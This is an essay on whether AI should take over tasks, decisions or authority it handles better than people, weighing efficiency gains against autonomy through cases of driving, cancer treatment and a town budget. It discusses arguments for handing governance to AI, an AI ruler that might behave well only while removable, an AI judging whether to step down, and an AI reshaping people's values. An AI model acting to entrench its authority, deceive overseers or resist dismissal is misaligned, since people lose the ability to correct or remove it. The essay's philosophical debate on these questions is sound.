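# Should AI take over the tasks it does better than people? Efficiency gains and human autonomy

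## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some work better than the people who used to do it, and the range of such work keeps growing. Whether people should let AI take over the tasks it does better is a question in ethics and political philosophy. Some say they should, for anything from driving a car to running a government. Others reply that human values change, so a system that serves people well now may serve them badly later, or that people lose something when they stop deciding for themselves, however good the results. The disagreement is partly about value and partly about facts, such as how well AI systems perform and whether people could take back control after giving it up.

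Three cases help keep the question concrete. A commuter drives to work. With her doctor, a cancer patient chooses between a harsh treatment that will probably buy more time and a mild one that will probably buy less. A town council divides next year's money among roads, schools, a library and a swimming pool, and sets the tax that pays for them.

Suppose an AI system does all three better, by a measure that everyone concerned accepts. Self-driving cars crash less often per mile. Patients who accept the AI's choice of treatment live longer and in less pain. Towns whose budgets the AI sets get better roads and schools for the same tax, and their residents like the result. Does it follow that the AI should drive, choose treatments and set budgets? It is easy to say yes to the car and hesitate over the budget. Since we have assumed that the AI is better at both, the hesitation must come from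 something other than performance.

Some evidence supports the assumption that AI can do at least some tasks better than people. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws lessons from administrative law, cites research suggesting that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges, and that AI systems can diagnose better than many doctors.

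The more generous half of the assumption is that people agree on the measure. Few people will dispute crashes per mile as a measure of safe driving. But patients who value both extra months of life and freedom from pain trade one against the other differently, and a retired swimmer and a parent of three may never agree on what makes a town's budget good. *The wrong question about AI*, an essay on automation, raises this worry about chatbots as company for lonely old people. The case for them is that care staff are scarce and a chatbot might do well on whatever a study measures. The essay argues that developers can in theory train a system towards any well-defined metric, so a good score cannot show whether the task suits a machine in the first place. That seems right, but the question remains, because people do sometimes agree on a measure and still have to work out what follows from it.

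### Task, decision and authority

"Letting the AI do it" can mean letting it carry out a task, make a decision, or have authority over which questions get decided. The town budget shows how much these differ.

Suppose the council has already voted on how much each service gets. The AI forecasts tax receipts, drafts the accounts, pays the contractors and warns the council when a department overspends. These are tasks, and *automation* means having a machine carry out a task from start to finish, without a person deciding each case.

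Or the council might set only the total and a few aims, such as safe roads and no tax rise, and leave the AI to decide how to split the money. If the AI moves funds from the library to road repair, the change stands unless the council objects. This is *delegation* as long as the council can overrule or dismiss the AI. To delegate is to give a task or decision to another agent while keeping the power to take it back. Governments have long delegated to expert agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* points out that the law sharply limits what these agencies may do, even where they know more than the legislature and the courts.

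Authority is a further step. An AI with authority over a town's budget decides what the budget is for, including whether the town should aim for growth or quiet, whether taxes may rise, which questions go to a vote, and who may vote on them. It might also decide whether it stays in that role. *Handover* means giving AI lasting authority of this kind over the direction of a society, whether or not people could take it back. Supporters of handover are called "handoverists", mostly by critics. One critic, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes the view as a belief in giving ultimate control to "some sort of all-powerful AI". But the AI need not be all-powerful. A town that permanently gave an ordinary budget system the final say over its priorities would be making a small handover.

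The other two cases divide in the same way. A car can steer, choose the route, or, if it is part of a system with authority over the roads, decide who may drive. A medical AI can deliver the radiation, choose the therapy, or decide what counts as a good outcome and whether the patient may refuse.

These boundaries are sometimes unclear. Almost any real task contains small decisions, and people already leave many of them to machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it uncharitable to treat giving up "some decision-making power" as a radical proposal, since an AI coding assistant makes decisions whenever it runs. The line between delegation and handover can also be unclear. A town may keep the legal right to dismiss its AI but discover after twenty years that nobody on the council knows how to write a budget. *Revocability* is how far people can in practice withdraw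 a delegation, given their skills, dependence and power. It comes in degrees, so a delegation can turn into something close to a handover without anyone voting for one.

The question became a public dispute among AI companies in November 2026, when the news site Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). The report described a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems, and quoted leaders at OpenAI and Meta who oppose a handover. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea of surrendering human free will and said the report blurred the difference between AI governing a society and AI completing a particular task.

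Some of the public argument is about whether AI will take over regardless of what anyone thinks, which is a separate question from whether it should. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has attacked what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball explains that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on AI and legal theory, notes that competition could force a company to replace employees it would rather keep, and that military rivalry may put similar pressure on states. Such pressure is not a reason to think the handover is desirable.

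### What people stand to gain and to lose

An *efficiency gain* is the improvement in results, cost or speed when AI does a task instead of people. Examples are fewer crashes per mile and a budget drafted in a day instead of three months. The term is broader here than in everyday use, where it suggests saving money, so it also covers a treatment choice that adds a year to a patient's life.

Efficiency gains have to be weighed against two kinds of self-government. *Personal autonomy* means directing one's own life by one's own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* defines it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulative or distorting outside forces. A patient exercises it when she picks the milder treatment because she wants to be well enough for her daughter's wedding, even if the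 harsher one would have let her live longer. *Self-determination* means a people directing its own common affairs. A town exercises it when the residents vote to keep the swimming pool open.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the ancient Greeks applied the concept of autonomy to city-states that governed themselves, and hardly ever explicitly to persons. According to a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, only in modern times did people come to treat the autonomy of individuals as a fundamental value in morality and politics. Philosophers have developed rival theories of why autonomy matters and how much.

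Personal autonomy and self-determination are worth distinguishing because AI can affect them differently. A self-driving car takes over the driving from a commuter, but it gives a blind passenger a freedom of movement that she did not have before. If an AI writes a town's budget, the residents may keep all their private choices and yet no longer govern themselves. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes this second kind of loss, in which people after a handover are "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. They might have every efficiency gain and a good deal of personal autonomy, but they would lack self-determination.

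*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves value at a given time. A budget system that learned its aims from a town's residents in 1990, when they wanted wide roads and plenty of parking, would have been aligned with them then. If their children want buses and trees, the same system is no longer aligned with the town, even though it still does what its makers built it to do. *Value change* is a shift in what people care about or think right, whether for better or worse.

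The last pair of terms is the most important. An *instrumental good* is valuable only for what it brings about. Chemotherapy is an example, since patients would gladly replace it with a harmless pill that gave the same chance of survival. An *intrinsic good* is valuable "in itself" or "for its own sake", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. Friendship is a common example. A person who learned that a friend of many years had been pretending would feel cheated, even if their evenings together had been as pleasant as those with a real friend.

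This suggests a rough test, which is to imagine getting the same results another way and ask whether anything of value would be lost. The commuter would probably lose nothing, unless she loves driving. People will disagree about the patient, since it is her body and her remaining time. They will disagree even more about the town, because some see council meetings as a tiresome way to get decent roads, while others see them as part of what makes the place a town of free citizens.

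A good can have both intrinsic and instrumental value. Deciding for oneself may be worth something for its own sake and also keep skills fresh, expose mistakes and make abuse harder. So not everyone who wants people to stay in charge is appealing to intrinsic value. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) warns that entrusting government to AI would leave the governed facing judgements they cannot audit and concentrate the capacity for self-correction among developers and operators. This objection is instrumental, so better auditing or a wider spread of control could in principle answer it. Improving the AI would not satisfy someone who values deciding for its own sake.

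### The argument and its second premise

With these terms in place, the argument for letting AI take over has a simple form. Let X be any activity.

1. An AI system does X better than people do.
2. What matters about X is how good the result is.
3. Therefore, an AI system should do X.

People who favour handing over control often begin with cars. Mills reports their argument that once statistics show autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. The second premise seems sound here, because people make most trips to get somewhere.

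The second premise must mean that *only* the result matters. If other things matter too, the conclusion does not follow, and someone has to weigh the gain against the loss. The second premise is true if doing or deciding X is a purely instrumental good, and the first premise then settles the matter. If doing or deciding X is partly an intrinsic good, the second premise is false, and showing that the AI does better is not enough, however large the efficiency gain. The AI might still be the right choice, because a large gain can outweigh a small loss.

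*Alignment as Jurisprudence* grants that even if AI systems were robustly aligned with their users' interests, people might not want them to replace human participation entirely. If AI became better at running regulatory programmes, the US central bank or the distribution of welfare benefits, people would have to ask how much of their own role in these activities to keep, given that performance would be worse. Someone can also think that AI should take over one task it does better but not another. Amodei, as Mills quotes him, wants to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, yet expects many cases in which people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse.

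A separate difficulty appears when X is "holding authority". *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* traces the idea that whoever sees more governs better through Plato's philosopher-king, Jeremy Bentham's calculus of happiness and the central planners whom Friedrich Hayek criticised. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate about whether better-educated citizens should have more votes, the philosopher David Estlund called such reasoning the "expert/boss fallacy" and objected, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

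Estlund argues that getting from "I know best" to "I may rule" requires a further premise, such as the principle that whoever knows best what the law should be may make and enforce it. Estlund thinks this principle is implausible because it would give Catholics a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism happened to be correct. Estlund holds that expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise.

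In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that "because I know best", when accurate, is a much more satisfactory ground for authority than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to a circular defence of democracy. The comparison challenges majority rule, but it does less to supply the missing premise that knowing best gives someone the right to rule, since one ground can be better than another without being good enough. A town that already trusts its AI to do budget calculations would therefore still need a reason to let it decide the town's goals.

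The main positions on the question part ways over this argument:

- The case for automating holds that people should hand over whatever AI does better, up to and including government, because results are what count.
- The case from value change holds that an AI aligned with today's values will not stay aligned, so that the first premise can be true now and false later.
- The case for deciding for ourselves holds that doing or deciding some things is part of what is good about them, so that the second premise fails for those things.
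- The case for keeping authority holds that people may delegate tasks and many decisions to AI, but should keep the power to set its aims and to take back what they have delegated.

A person can hold more than one of the last three. Someone who expects the town's values to change and also thinks the town should set its own course has two independent reasons to keep the final say over the budget.

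## The case for automating what AI does better

The case for letting AI take over a task is strongest when people endanger others by doing it themselves. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, more than half of them pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. If self-driving cars would halve road deaths, an assumption that crash records can test, a country with 10,000 deaths a year could save 5,000 people a year by replacing its human drivers. Some of those people would be motorists who knew the risks and liked driving, but others would be children crossing the road, who had no say in who or what was driving.

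The driver's freedom is a weak objection to this. Nearly everyone accepts laws against drunk driving because it endangers other people. If sober human drivers turn out to be more dangerous than machines, the same reasoning applies to them. A defender of automation can grant that some people value driving for its own sake, and can let them do it on private tracks, but would deny that their enjoyment entitles them to expose strangers to a risk that a machine would remove.

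This argument applies better to some activities than others. If a cancer patient picks the worse treatment, most of the harm falls on her, so protecting other people isn't a reason to take the choice from her. But if a hospital lets doctors read scans because they find the work rewarding, and they miss more tumours than an AI would, the harm falls on their patients.

A town council seems more like a doctor than a patient, because nearly all its decisions affect people other than the councillors, including children too young to vote and residents who voted for somebody else. A councillor has no personal right to spend other people's taxes badly. If the argument for automating driving works because the harm falls on others, it should also apply to the town budget, even though people are more hesitant there. The residents might reply that the council acts for them and that they want to govern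 themselves. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what a government is for.

### The state as a service provider

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) that the state is a service provider, and that people may automate service providers. He concludes that robots should legislate if they would do it better than humans.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which treats a legislature like a water company. If the comparison holds, who or what runs the legislature hardly matters, as long as the water is clean and cheap. But if a legislature is more like a family deciding where to live, an outsider should not choose for them, even one with better taste in houses. Much of what states do resembles running a water company, and few residents want to help issue parking permits or inspect drains. The comparison is less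 convincing when residents have to settle what they owe one another, such as whether people who never swim should pay for the pool.

In *AI*, a newsletter article on the dispute, Parekh (2026) reports Alexander's distinction between two views that critics often confuse. *Successionism* holds that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. *Handoverism*, as Alexander defines it, holds that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve those interests. Alexander finds handoverism plausible but is not proposing that AI should replace humanity, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. Teslo, cited by Parekh, estimates that some version of handoverism is held by 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies and by a larger share of people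 in core roles inside them. This estimate is an impression from conversations, not a survey result, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing.

Parekh's essay proposes five forms a handover could take: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most of the names come from politics or political theory, and the models behind them suggest how much each arrangement would leave to people.

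- Kemalism is the founding doctrine of the Turkish republic. Turkey's army long regarded itself as its guardian, and forced out four governments between 1960 and 1997. An AI in the army's place would leave everyday politics to people and step in only to protect the constitution. The town council could close the swimming pool, but it could not cancel the next election.
- A President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI, would run the executive. If the office kept its usual limits, people would still write the laws, sit as judges and choose a different president when the term ran out.
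- A Parliament of Angels would put well-meaning AIs in the legislature. People would live under laws that they had not written, although they might still choose the legislators, and several AIs could check one another.
- A night-watchman state, in political philosophy, is one that only protects people against violence, theft and fraud. An AI watchman would let people settle everything else, including the whole of the town's budget, but it would control the use of force.
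- In the last proposal, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it, in a prompt that Teslo quotes, to "please arrange the world as you see fit". They would keep whatever the AI thought they should keep.

The proposals seem to be ordered by how hard it would be to take power back, which would explain why the watchman comes after the parliament even though it would decide much less. The watchman would control all the force there is, so nobody could dismiss it, whereas voters could dissolve a parliament that commands no army.

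The reasoning behind the last proposal is presumably that if an AI really is wiser than people and wants what is good for them, any further instruction is either redundant or a change for the worse. Zhou (2026), who counts Alexander as a role model, lists the idea in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* with other recent cases in which people stand back while AI does the work. In one of them, a friend of Zhou's spent a couple of days prompting Claude to optimise a speedrun of the video game *Pokémon Blue*, which the friend had never run, and set a world record. Nobody needed the speedrun, though, and it is fair to wonder what the friend had achieved. A defender of handover can agree about games and still think that drains, courts and hospitals are different.

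### A handover after a long delay

Alexander's proposals are mostly about where a society might end up, while the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a way of getting there. In the forecasting group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a race between AI companies leads either to human extinction or to an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario describes what its six authors would like to happen instead. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In *AI 2040*, the post that introduced the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction, and that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo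 explains that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

By the scenario's epilogue, AIs may be competent enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of the remaining problems, and the authors think people should by then mostly be handing those problems to them. They still sketch what the solutions might look like, so that readers can judge more than a promise that AIs will find them. Teslo, a critic, calls the scenario the most concrete account available of such a handover.

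The years of delay matter because a handover to AI now could amount to a handover to the AI's owners. According to the AI Futures Project, if a company aligned its AI during the present race, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Someone can therefore support an eventual handover and strongly oppose one now, and that combination is more common than the word "handoverist" suggests.

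In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander presents the scenario as a minimum standard for other proposals. Anyone with a different AI policy should have to say where it leads and whether that outcome is at least as good. Mowshowitz applies a similar test and makes a gloomier case for handover, arguing that it is deeply unwanted and not a good solution, but that the known alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligent AI in the first place. That exception is large because it limits the argument's appeal to people who already take superintelligence as given, while others can treat the argument as a reason not to build it.

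### From good results to a right to rule

None of this yet answers Estlund's objection that knowing best does not give anyone authority over others. Probably the best answer available to supporters of handing tasks over to AI comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about human governments. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) proposes the *normal justification thesis*, which holds that the normal way to show that A has legitimate authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

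Two further claims go with the thesis. The first is that authorities should base their directives on the reasons that already apply to the people they direct, so a tax official may not invent purposes for the taxpayers. The second is that a directive replaces some of those reasons in a person's deliberation, rather than being one more reason to weigh with the rest. Raz called the whole account the "service conception" of authority, and it is close to Alexander's picture of the state.

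People benefit from an AI's better judgment only if they sometimes accept it over their own. Suppose a town engineer has to judge whether each of 100 bridges will need repair before winter. The engineer alone gets 70 right, and an AI gets 90 right. If the engineer overrules the AI whenever they disagree, the final list is the engineer's own, with 70 right, and the town gains nothing from the AI. If the engineer always defers, the town gets 90 right. It can do better than 90 only if the engineer overrules the AI in some cases and is right in more than half of them.

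Suppose an AI advises the cancer patient. She already wants to live longer, dreads pain, and wants to be well enough for her daughter's wedding. We compare how well she would act on these reasons by following the AI's recommendations with how well she would act on them by working things out with her doctor. If the AI predicts survival and side effects much more accurately, she will probably do better by accepting its predictions than by arguing with them. But when she decides how many months the wedding is worth, she may know her own reasons better than any system does, or what counts as a reason may depend partly on her. The AI could then have authority over her on the medical facts but not on the final choice. She can also ask a second adviser or ignore both.

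The same reasoning might justify an AI ruler. In *Rule by AI*, an interview with Claude, Koenfucius (2026) asks why anyone would stop at AIs that advise politicians if people had really solved alignment. On Raz's thesis, an AI would need a stronger justification to rule than to advise.

Unlike an adviser, who needs to help only one person, a ruler issues the same law to everyone. But Raz's test of authority applies person by person and subject by subject. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even though the rest of us are. Likewise, an AI that sets a budget might have authority on road repair over most residents, but not over one who understands roads better than it does. Advocates of handing decisions to AI have a good reply if a superintelligence would outperform every resident on every subject, because then nobody would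 be exempt.

The residents' reasons also conflict, since the retired swimmer wants the pool, the parent of three wants smaller classes, and no budget fully satisfies both. This is a smaller problem than it looks, because reasons in Raz's sense are not the same as wants. Both residents have reason to pay a fair share and treat their neighbours decently, and an AI that was good at finding a fair division could help them do so. Some problems, such as which side of the road to drive on, need only a single answer that everybody follows, and there a ruler that people obey is useful almost regardless of what it picks. It is much less certain that a town's budget has one fair division for an AI to find.

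The thesis offers less support for a permanent handover. An authority that passes Raz's test has a claim to obedience because following it works better than the alternative, and it loses that claim when this stops being true. Evidence that AI does better this year therefore cannot justify an arrangement that people will be unable to end in thirty years, unless somebody also shows that the AI will still be doing better then. Raz also exempted matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and how much this exemption covers is disputed.

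### The impartial version

Raz's thesis is about the reasons of the people who are to obey. In a more radical argument, everyone a decision affects, now or later, counts, and humans have no special standing, so a group's loss of power is not bad in itself. Britain's hereditary peers could block a national budget until 1911, when Parliament took that power away. They lost influence relative to everyone else, but hardly anybody thinks the country became worse off. Aristocracies elsewhere lost far more, and their descendants now live longer and more comfortably than the dukes did. Perhaps humanity could lose relative power in the same way without making the world worse, and human welfare could even improve.

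The research organisation Forethought directly defends such a handoff in its newsletter. It argues that, on several plausible views, a decision-making system is desirable because it makes good decisions, not because people have a democratic say in them. It adds that future decisions could affect billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans, and finds it hard to believe that the harm of disenfranchising humans could outweigh what is at stake for those beings.

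Suppose that handing decisions to an AI lowers every living person's well-being, but the AI's better decisions benefit a billion times as many other beings. Even if each of them gains only a millionth of what each person loses, the total gain is a thousand times the total loss. But if the AI's decisions are slightly worse than ours, and each of those beings loses that same small amount, the total harm is a thousand times what humans gain by keeping control. The number of beings affected therefore makes it more important to choose the better decision-maker, but it is not evidence of which one is better.

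The aristocracy comparison has a weakness. When the peers lost their veto, power passed from a few hundred families to the representatives of millions, and in most countries the heirs of dukes and counts can now vote and stand for office like everybody else. In a handover to AI, power would pass from billions of people to a few systems, and the people would not become equal members of whatever governs them. A defender of the handover can reply that this objection again assumes that participation matters apart from results, and to some extent that is true. But aristocrats governed badly partly because they didn't have to answer to anyone else, so one can also read the history as evidence about results. On that reading, unaccountable rulers neglect the people beneath them, which is a reason against the handover.

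Forethought also proposes a compromise in which humans keep the resources near them and leave the rest to AIs. People would then stay involved in the decisions they care about most. From an impartial point of view, this gives up very little, since nearly everything of value in a vast future would lie far from them. It would also address much of the ordinary person's worry, provided that the AIs kept respecting the boundary.

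### Measures, trust and dismissal

People have not agreed on what counts as better in most of politics, but some improvements don't require them to agree. Suppose a council's budget repairs 40 kilometres of road and opens the pool for 200 days, and an AI finds a way to repair 50 kilometres and open the pool for 250 days with the same money. Nobody who cares about roads, swimming or both has any reason to prefer the council's plan. If human governments are as wasteful as supporters of handing government to AI believe, many such improvements may be possible.

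The gains from removing waste run out, however. After that, the AI can repair more road only by closing the pool more often, and skill with money does not settle how many days of swimming a kilometre of repaired road is worth. The handoverist has two replies. One is that human councils have no agreed measure either, and somebody still has to decide, so the AI could ask the residents what they want and combine their answers at least as fairly as an election does. In the interview by Koenfucius, Claude says a ruler would have to know every relevant fact, including what people want. This reply is sensible, but it lets the residents set the weights, so it falls short of Alexander's fifth proposal. The other reply is that a superintelligence would work out the right weights for itself, as *AI 2040* hopes its philosophically competent AIs would. This assumes that right weights exist, and people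 might find them repellent. Part of Forethought's response is that the future is likely to fall far short of ideal by default, so the AIs' choices could be an improvement without matching an ideal human future.

Alexander's last proposal applies only after people have satisfied themselves that the AI is benevolent, and Teslo doubts that they ever could. Self-driving cars are much easier to test. A few hundred million miles of driving produce enough crashes to measure their safety, each crash has limited effects, and a car has nothing to gain by driving well only during the trial. An AI ruler might behave perfectly while people could still remove it and differently afterwards. On Raz's account, this is more than a practical difficulty, because Raz later added that people must be able to know whether an authority meets the conditions for legitimacy. Even a perfectly benevolent AI would not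 yet have a claim to obedience if nobody could check that it was benevolent.

Handoverists can answer that nobody verifies human leaders either, and that voters regularly give great power to people they know mostly from television. This is partly right, but voters also limit what leaders may do and for how long, because they cannot verify them. *AI 2040* proposes a better answer, which is to wait, publish the research and hand over only when there are grounds for confidence. The AI Futures Project believes the industry has no remotely adequate plan for controlling superintelligence. Its members also accept that the philosophical competence their epilogue relies on may be very hard to produce and may not come about by default. These difficulties do not refute Alexander's proposal as a claim about what people should do if they had a trustworthy AI, but the proposal gives them no reason to act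 before they have one.

The comparison with services is weakest when something goes wrong. A commuter who dislikes one taxi company can call another, and a town can replace its auditor. This power to leave is a large part of what keeps a service good. People cannot leave a state so easily, which is why they have elections, and an AI with lasting authority could dispense with elections too. Alexander's weaker proposals can escape this objection, because a President Claude with a fixed term is still an employee. The watchman and the god cannot, and their defenders have to reply that a truly benevolent AI would step down if people had good reason to want it gone. Perhaps it would, but the AI itself would decide whether their reason was good.

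Consent is a related problem. Teslo asks where most of humanity would get to agree to such a regime. The case for automation began with a child on a crossing who had not chosen to be put at risk by other people's driving. People who never wanted an AI ruler would also have to live with a choice others had made, so a defender who cares about the child has some reason to care about them. The defender can fairly respond that every existing state also governs people who never agreed to it, and that refusing a handover has victims too, such as patients who die because human officials ran the health service badly. The lack of consent therefore does not settle the matter by itself, but it does matter whether the people who object can reopen the question later.

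One way to let people reverse a decision to be governed by AI is to set an end date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new institutions of global governance explicitly temporary, to avoid committing civilisation to one course too early. An AI that had to win renewal every ten years would give people most of the efficiency gain and a chance to correct a mistake. People would also have to remain able to govern without it. On these terms, defenders of AI government are asking for delegation on a very large scale. If they reject the terms, they have to explain why an AI that deserves to stay in power could not be expected to win the next vote.

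## The case that alignment with present values is temporary

An AI government that has to win renewal every ten years gives people a way out if the AI malfunctions or turns out to have been pretending. There is also a reason for renewal that applies to an AI working exactly as its makers intended, which is that people change their minds about what is worth having. The argument goes as follows:

1. At the handover, the AI is aligned with the values people hold at the time.
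2. Those values will change.
3. An AI in control will either go on acting on the old values or help to shape the new ones.
4. If it goes on acting on the old values, it is no longer aligned. If it shapes the new ones, its match with them is poor evidence that it serves people well, because it helped to produce them.
5. So the alignment that justified giving the AI control will in time stop justifying it.

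Suppose the town whose residents wanted roads and parking in 1990 had permanently handed its budget to an AI. In 2020 the AI still spends 40 per cent on roads and car parks and 5 per cent on buses and trees, though the residents' children would prefer 15 per cent and 30 per cent. It still repairs a kilometre of road for less than any council could, so it is doing as well as ever by every measure the town agreed on in 1990, even though its spending reflects the parents' priorities rather than their children's.

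The other half of step 3 is harder to spot. Suppose the AI closed the pool in 1995, when few residents swam. By 2020 hardly anyone in the town has learned to swim, and a survey finds almost no demand for a pool. The budget matches what residents want, partly because closing the pool changed what they want. Human councils also shape what residents want, but their members change, and a rival candidate can always promise a pool.

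The argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. People in 2060 will presumably still want cars that don't hit children, so value change is a weak reason to keep people driving. It becomes a better reason the more a job consists of choosing aims, and setting the direction of a society is almost entirely a matter of choosing aims.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, which means that they may use it and enjoy what it yields while they are alive. The dead have no rights over it. If they could leave their debts to their successors, the earth would belong to the dead. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that this principle was a commonplace that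 natural-law writers had insisted on since at least the seventeenth century.

Jefferson then calculated how long a generation lasts. If everyone turned 21 on the same day and died together 34 years later, they could bind themselves for 34 years at 21 and for only one year at 54. Real generations overlap, so he counted from the date of a decision until most of the adults alive on that date had died. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he concluded, every debt, law and constitution lapses, and anyone who enforces one longer commits "an act of force and not of right". This period depends on how long people live. If births were steady and everybody lived to exactly 81, half of the adults would be dead after 30 years.

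This argument differs from the one about alignment because Jefferson's principle would apply even to children who agreed with their parents about everything. His complaint is that the law was never theirs. So even a society whose values hardly changed would have to choose its AI again.

Jefferson also considered the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. He replied that this would be enough only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, he wrote, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them. These obstacles help keep a law in force until someone repeals it. They would also help keep an AI in place until someone dismissed it, especially if the councillors relied on it for advice. If the AI's mandate expired instead, its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it.

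In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a reply of February 1790, Madison objected that some debts benefit the unborn, such as those taken on to repel an invader, and that the living owe something for improvements the dead have made. He also expected chaos when laws lapsed, because the obstacles that make it hard to repeal a bad law would make it just as hard to renew a good one, and most property rights would disappear in the meantime. The town would have a smaller version of this problem if its AI's mandate ended on 1 January and the council could not agree on a renewal, because nobody would pay the contractors.

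Madison preferred to infer consent from the absence of dissent. That is sensible for ordinary laws, but silence indicates consent only where objecting might achieve something. Residents who could dismiss their AI and never try have arguably accepted it. After a permanent handover, they might be silent because objecting is pointless or because the AI has persuaded them to accept it. Madison's reply therefore supports long delegations well but gives little support to a permanent handover.

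### Value lock-in

Jefferson could count on the people who enforced old laws to die eventually. The philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) considers what would happen if they did not. According to *What is lock in*, MacAskill uses "lock-in" to mean that one ideology or value system takes control of part or all of the world and persists for an extremely long time. One of his examples is ancient China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in which many philosophies competed. Confucianism then became the official doctrine and remained so for most of the next two thousand years.

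Some eighty generations reinterpreted Confucianism as they passed it on. MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove this source of change. In passages that Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reproduces, he notes that someone could specify what the future should look like and build an AGI to achieve it. The system would not age, and it could make back-ups and copy itself onto new machines. Once no rival value system remained, its ideology could in principle last as long as civilisation does. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* adds that AGI would make it possible to preserve very nuanced specifications of value, and so to build long-lived institutions with a wide variety of goals. Presumably an AGI could also work out what an institution's founders would have said about cases they never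 imagined, which no constitution can do.

MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not after it has set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022), a critical reading of his book, describes the claims behind this comparison as contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to run from early plasticity to later rigidity. The argument that alignment is temporary doesn't need most of these claims or any theory of history, because the problem arises even if values change only between two generations in one town. If nobody can steer future values, an AI can't shape them either, but it can still govern people by aims they have given up.

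Lock-in exposes a gap in the numbered argument, however. An AI might prevent values from changing, perhaps by teaching every child exactly what the residents of 1990 believed. Step 2 would then be false, and the AI would stay perfectly aligned forever. Most people would think this worse than a mismatch, so their concern must have something to do with people losing the ability to revise their values and act on the revision, and not only with the mismatch.

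### An AI that keeps up

The simplest reply to the argument is that an AI doesn't have to keep following the values of 1990. It could ask residents every year what they want and adjust the budget. This would solve the problem with the roads and the trees, and any sensible version of AI government would include it.

A yearly survey would not solve the problem of the pool. An AI whose job is to keep residents satisfied can change the budget or change what residents want, and persuading people that they don't need a pool may cost much less than building one. The designers could forbid it to persuade, but it would still influence people. Children will grow up with whatever budget it sets, and even plain information changes minds. Residents who learn that the pool costs three times what they thought may stop wanting it, and nobody would call that manipulation. The designers need a way to tell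 acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, and the survey can't provide one because it records only the opinions that result.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a similar problem in a single life. Some experiences, such as having a first child, change what people care about in ways they cannot appreciate beforehand. In Paul's best-known example, a person can choose to become a vampire, and all the friends who have done so say they love it and would never go back. The friends are sincere, but they are judging by the values they have as vampires. Their enthusiasm is little help in deciding whether the change is good by the person's present values, or why the vampires' values should count for more. Residents' delight with the AI that brought them up would be limited evidence for the same reason.

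An AI need not intend any of this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly reliably only because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces human work and thought, people lose some of the influence they have through voting and consumer choice, and some of the less visible influence they have because they are needed. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on influencing public opinion and policy, which makes further replacement easier. On this account, values could shift towards whatever suits the machines' owners even if no machine deceives anyone. Experiments can measure how strongly AI systems already influence people's opinions.

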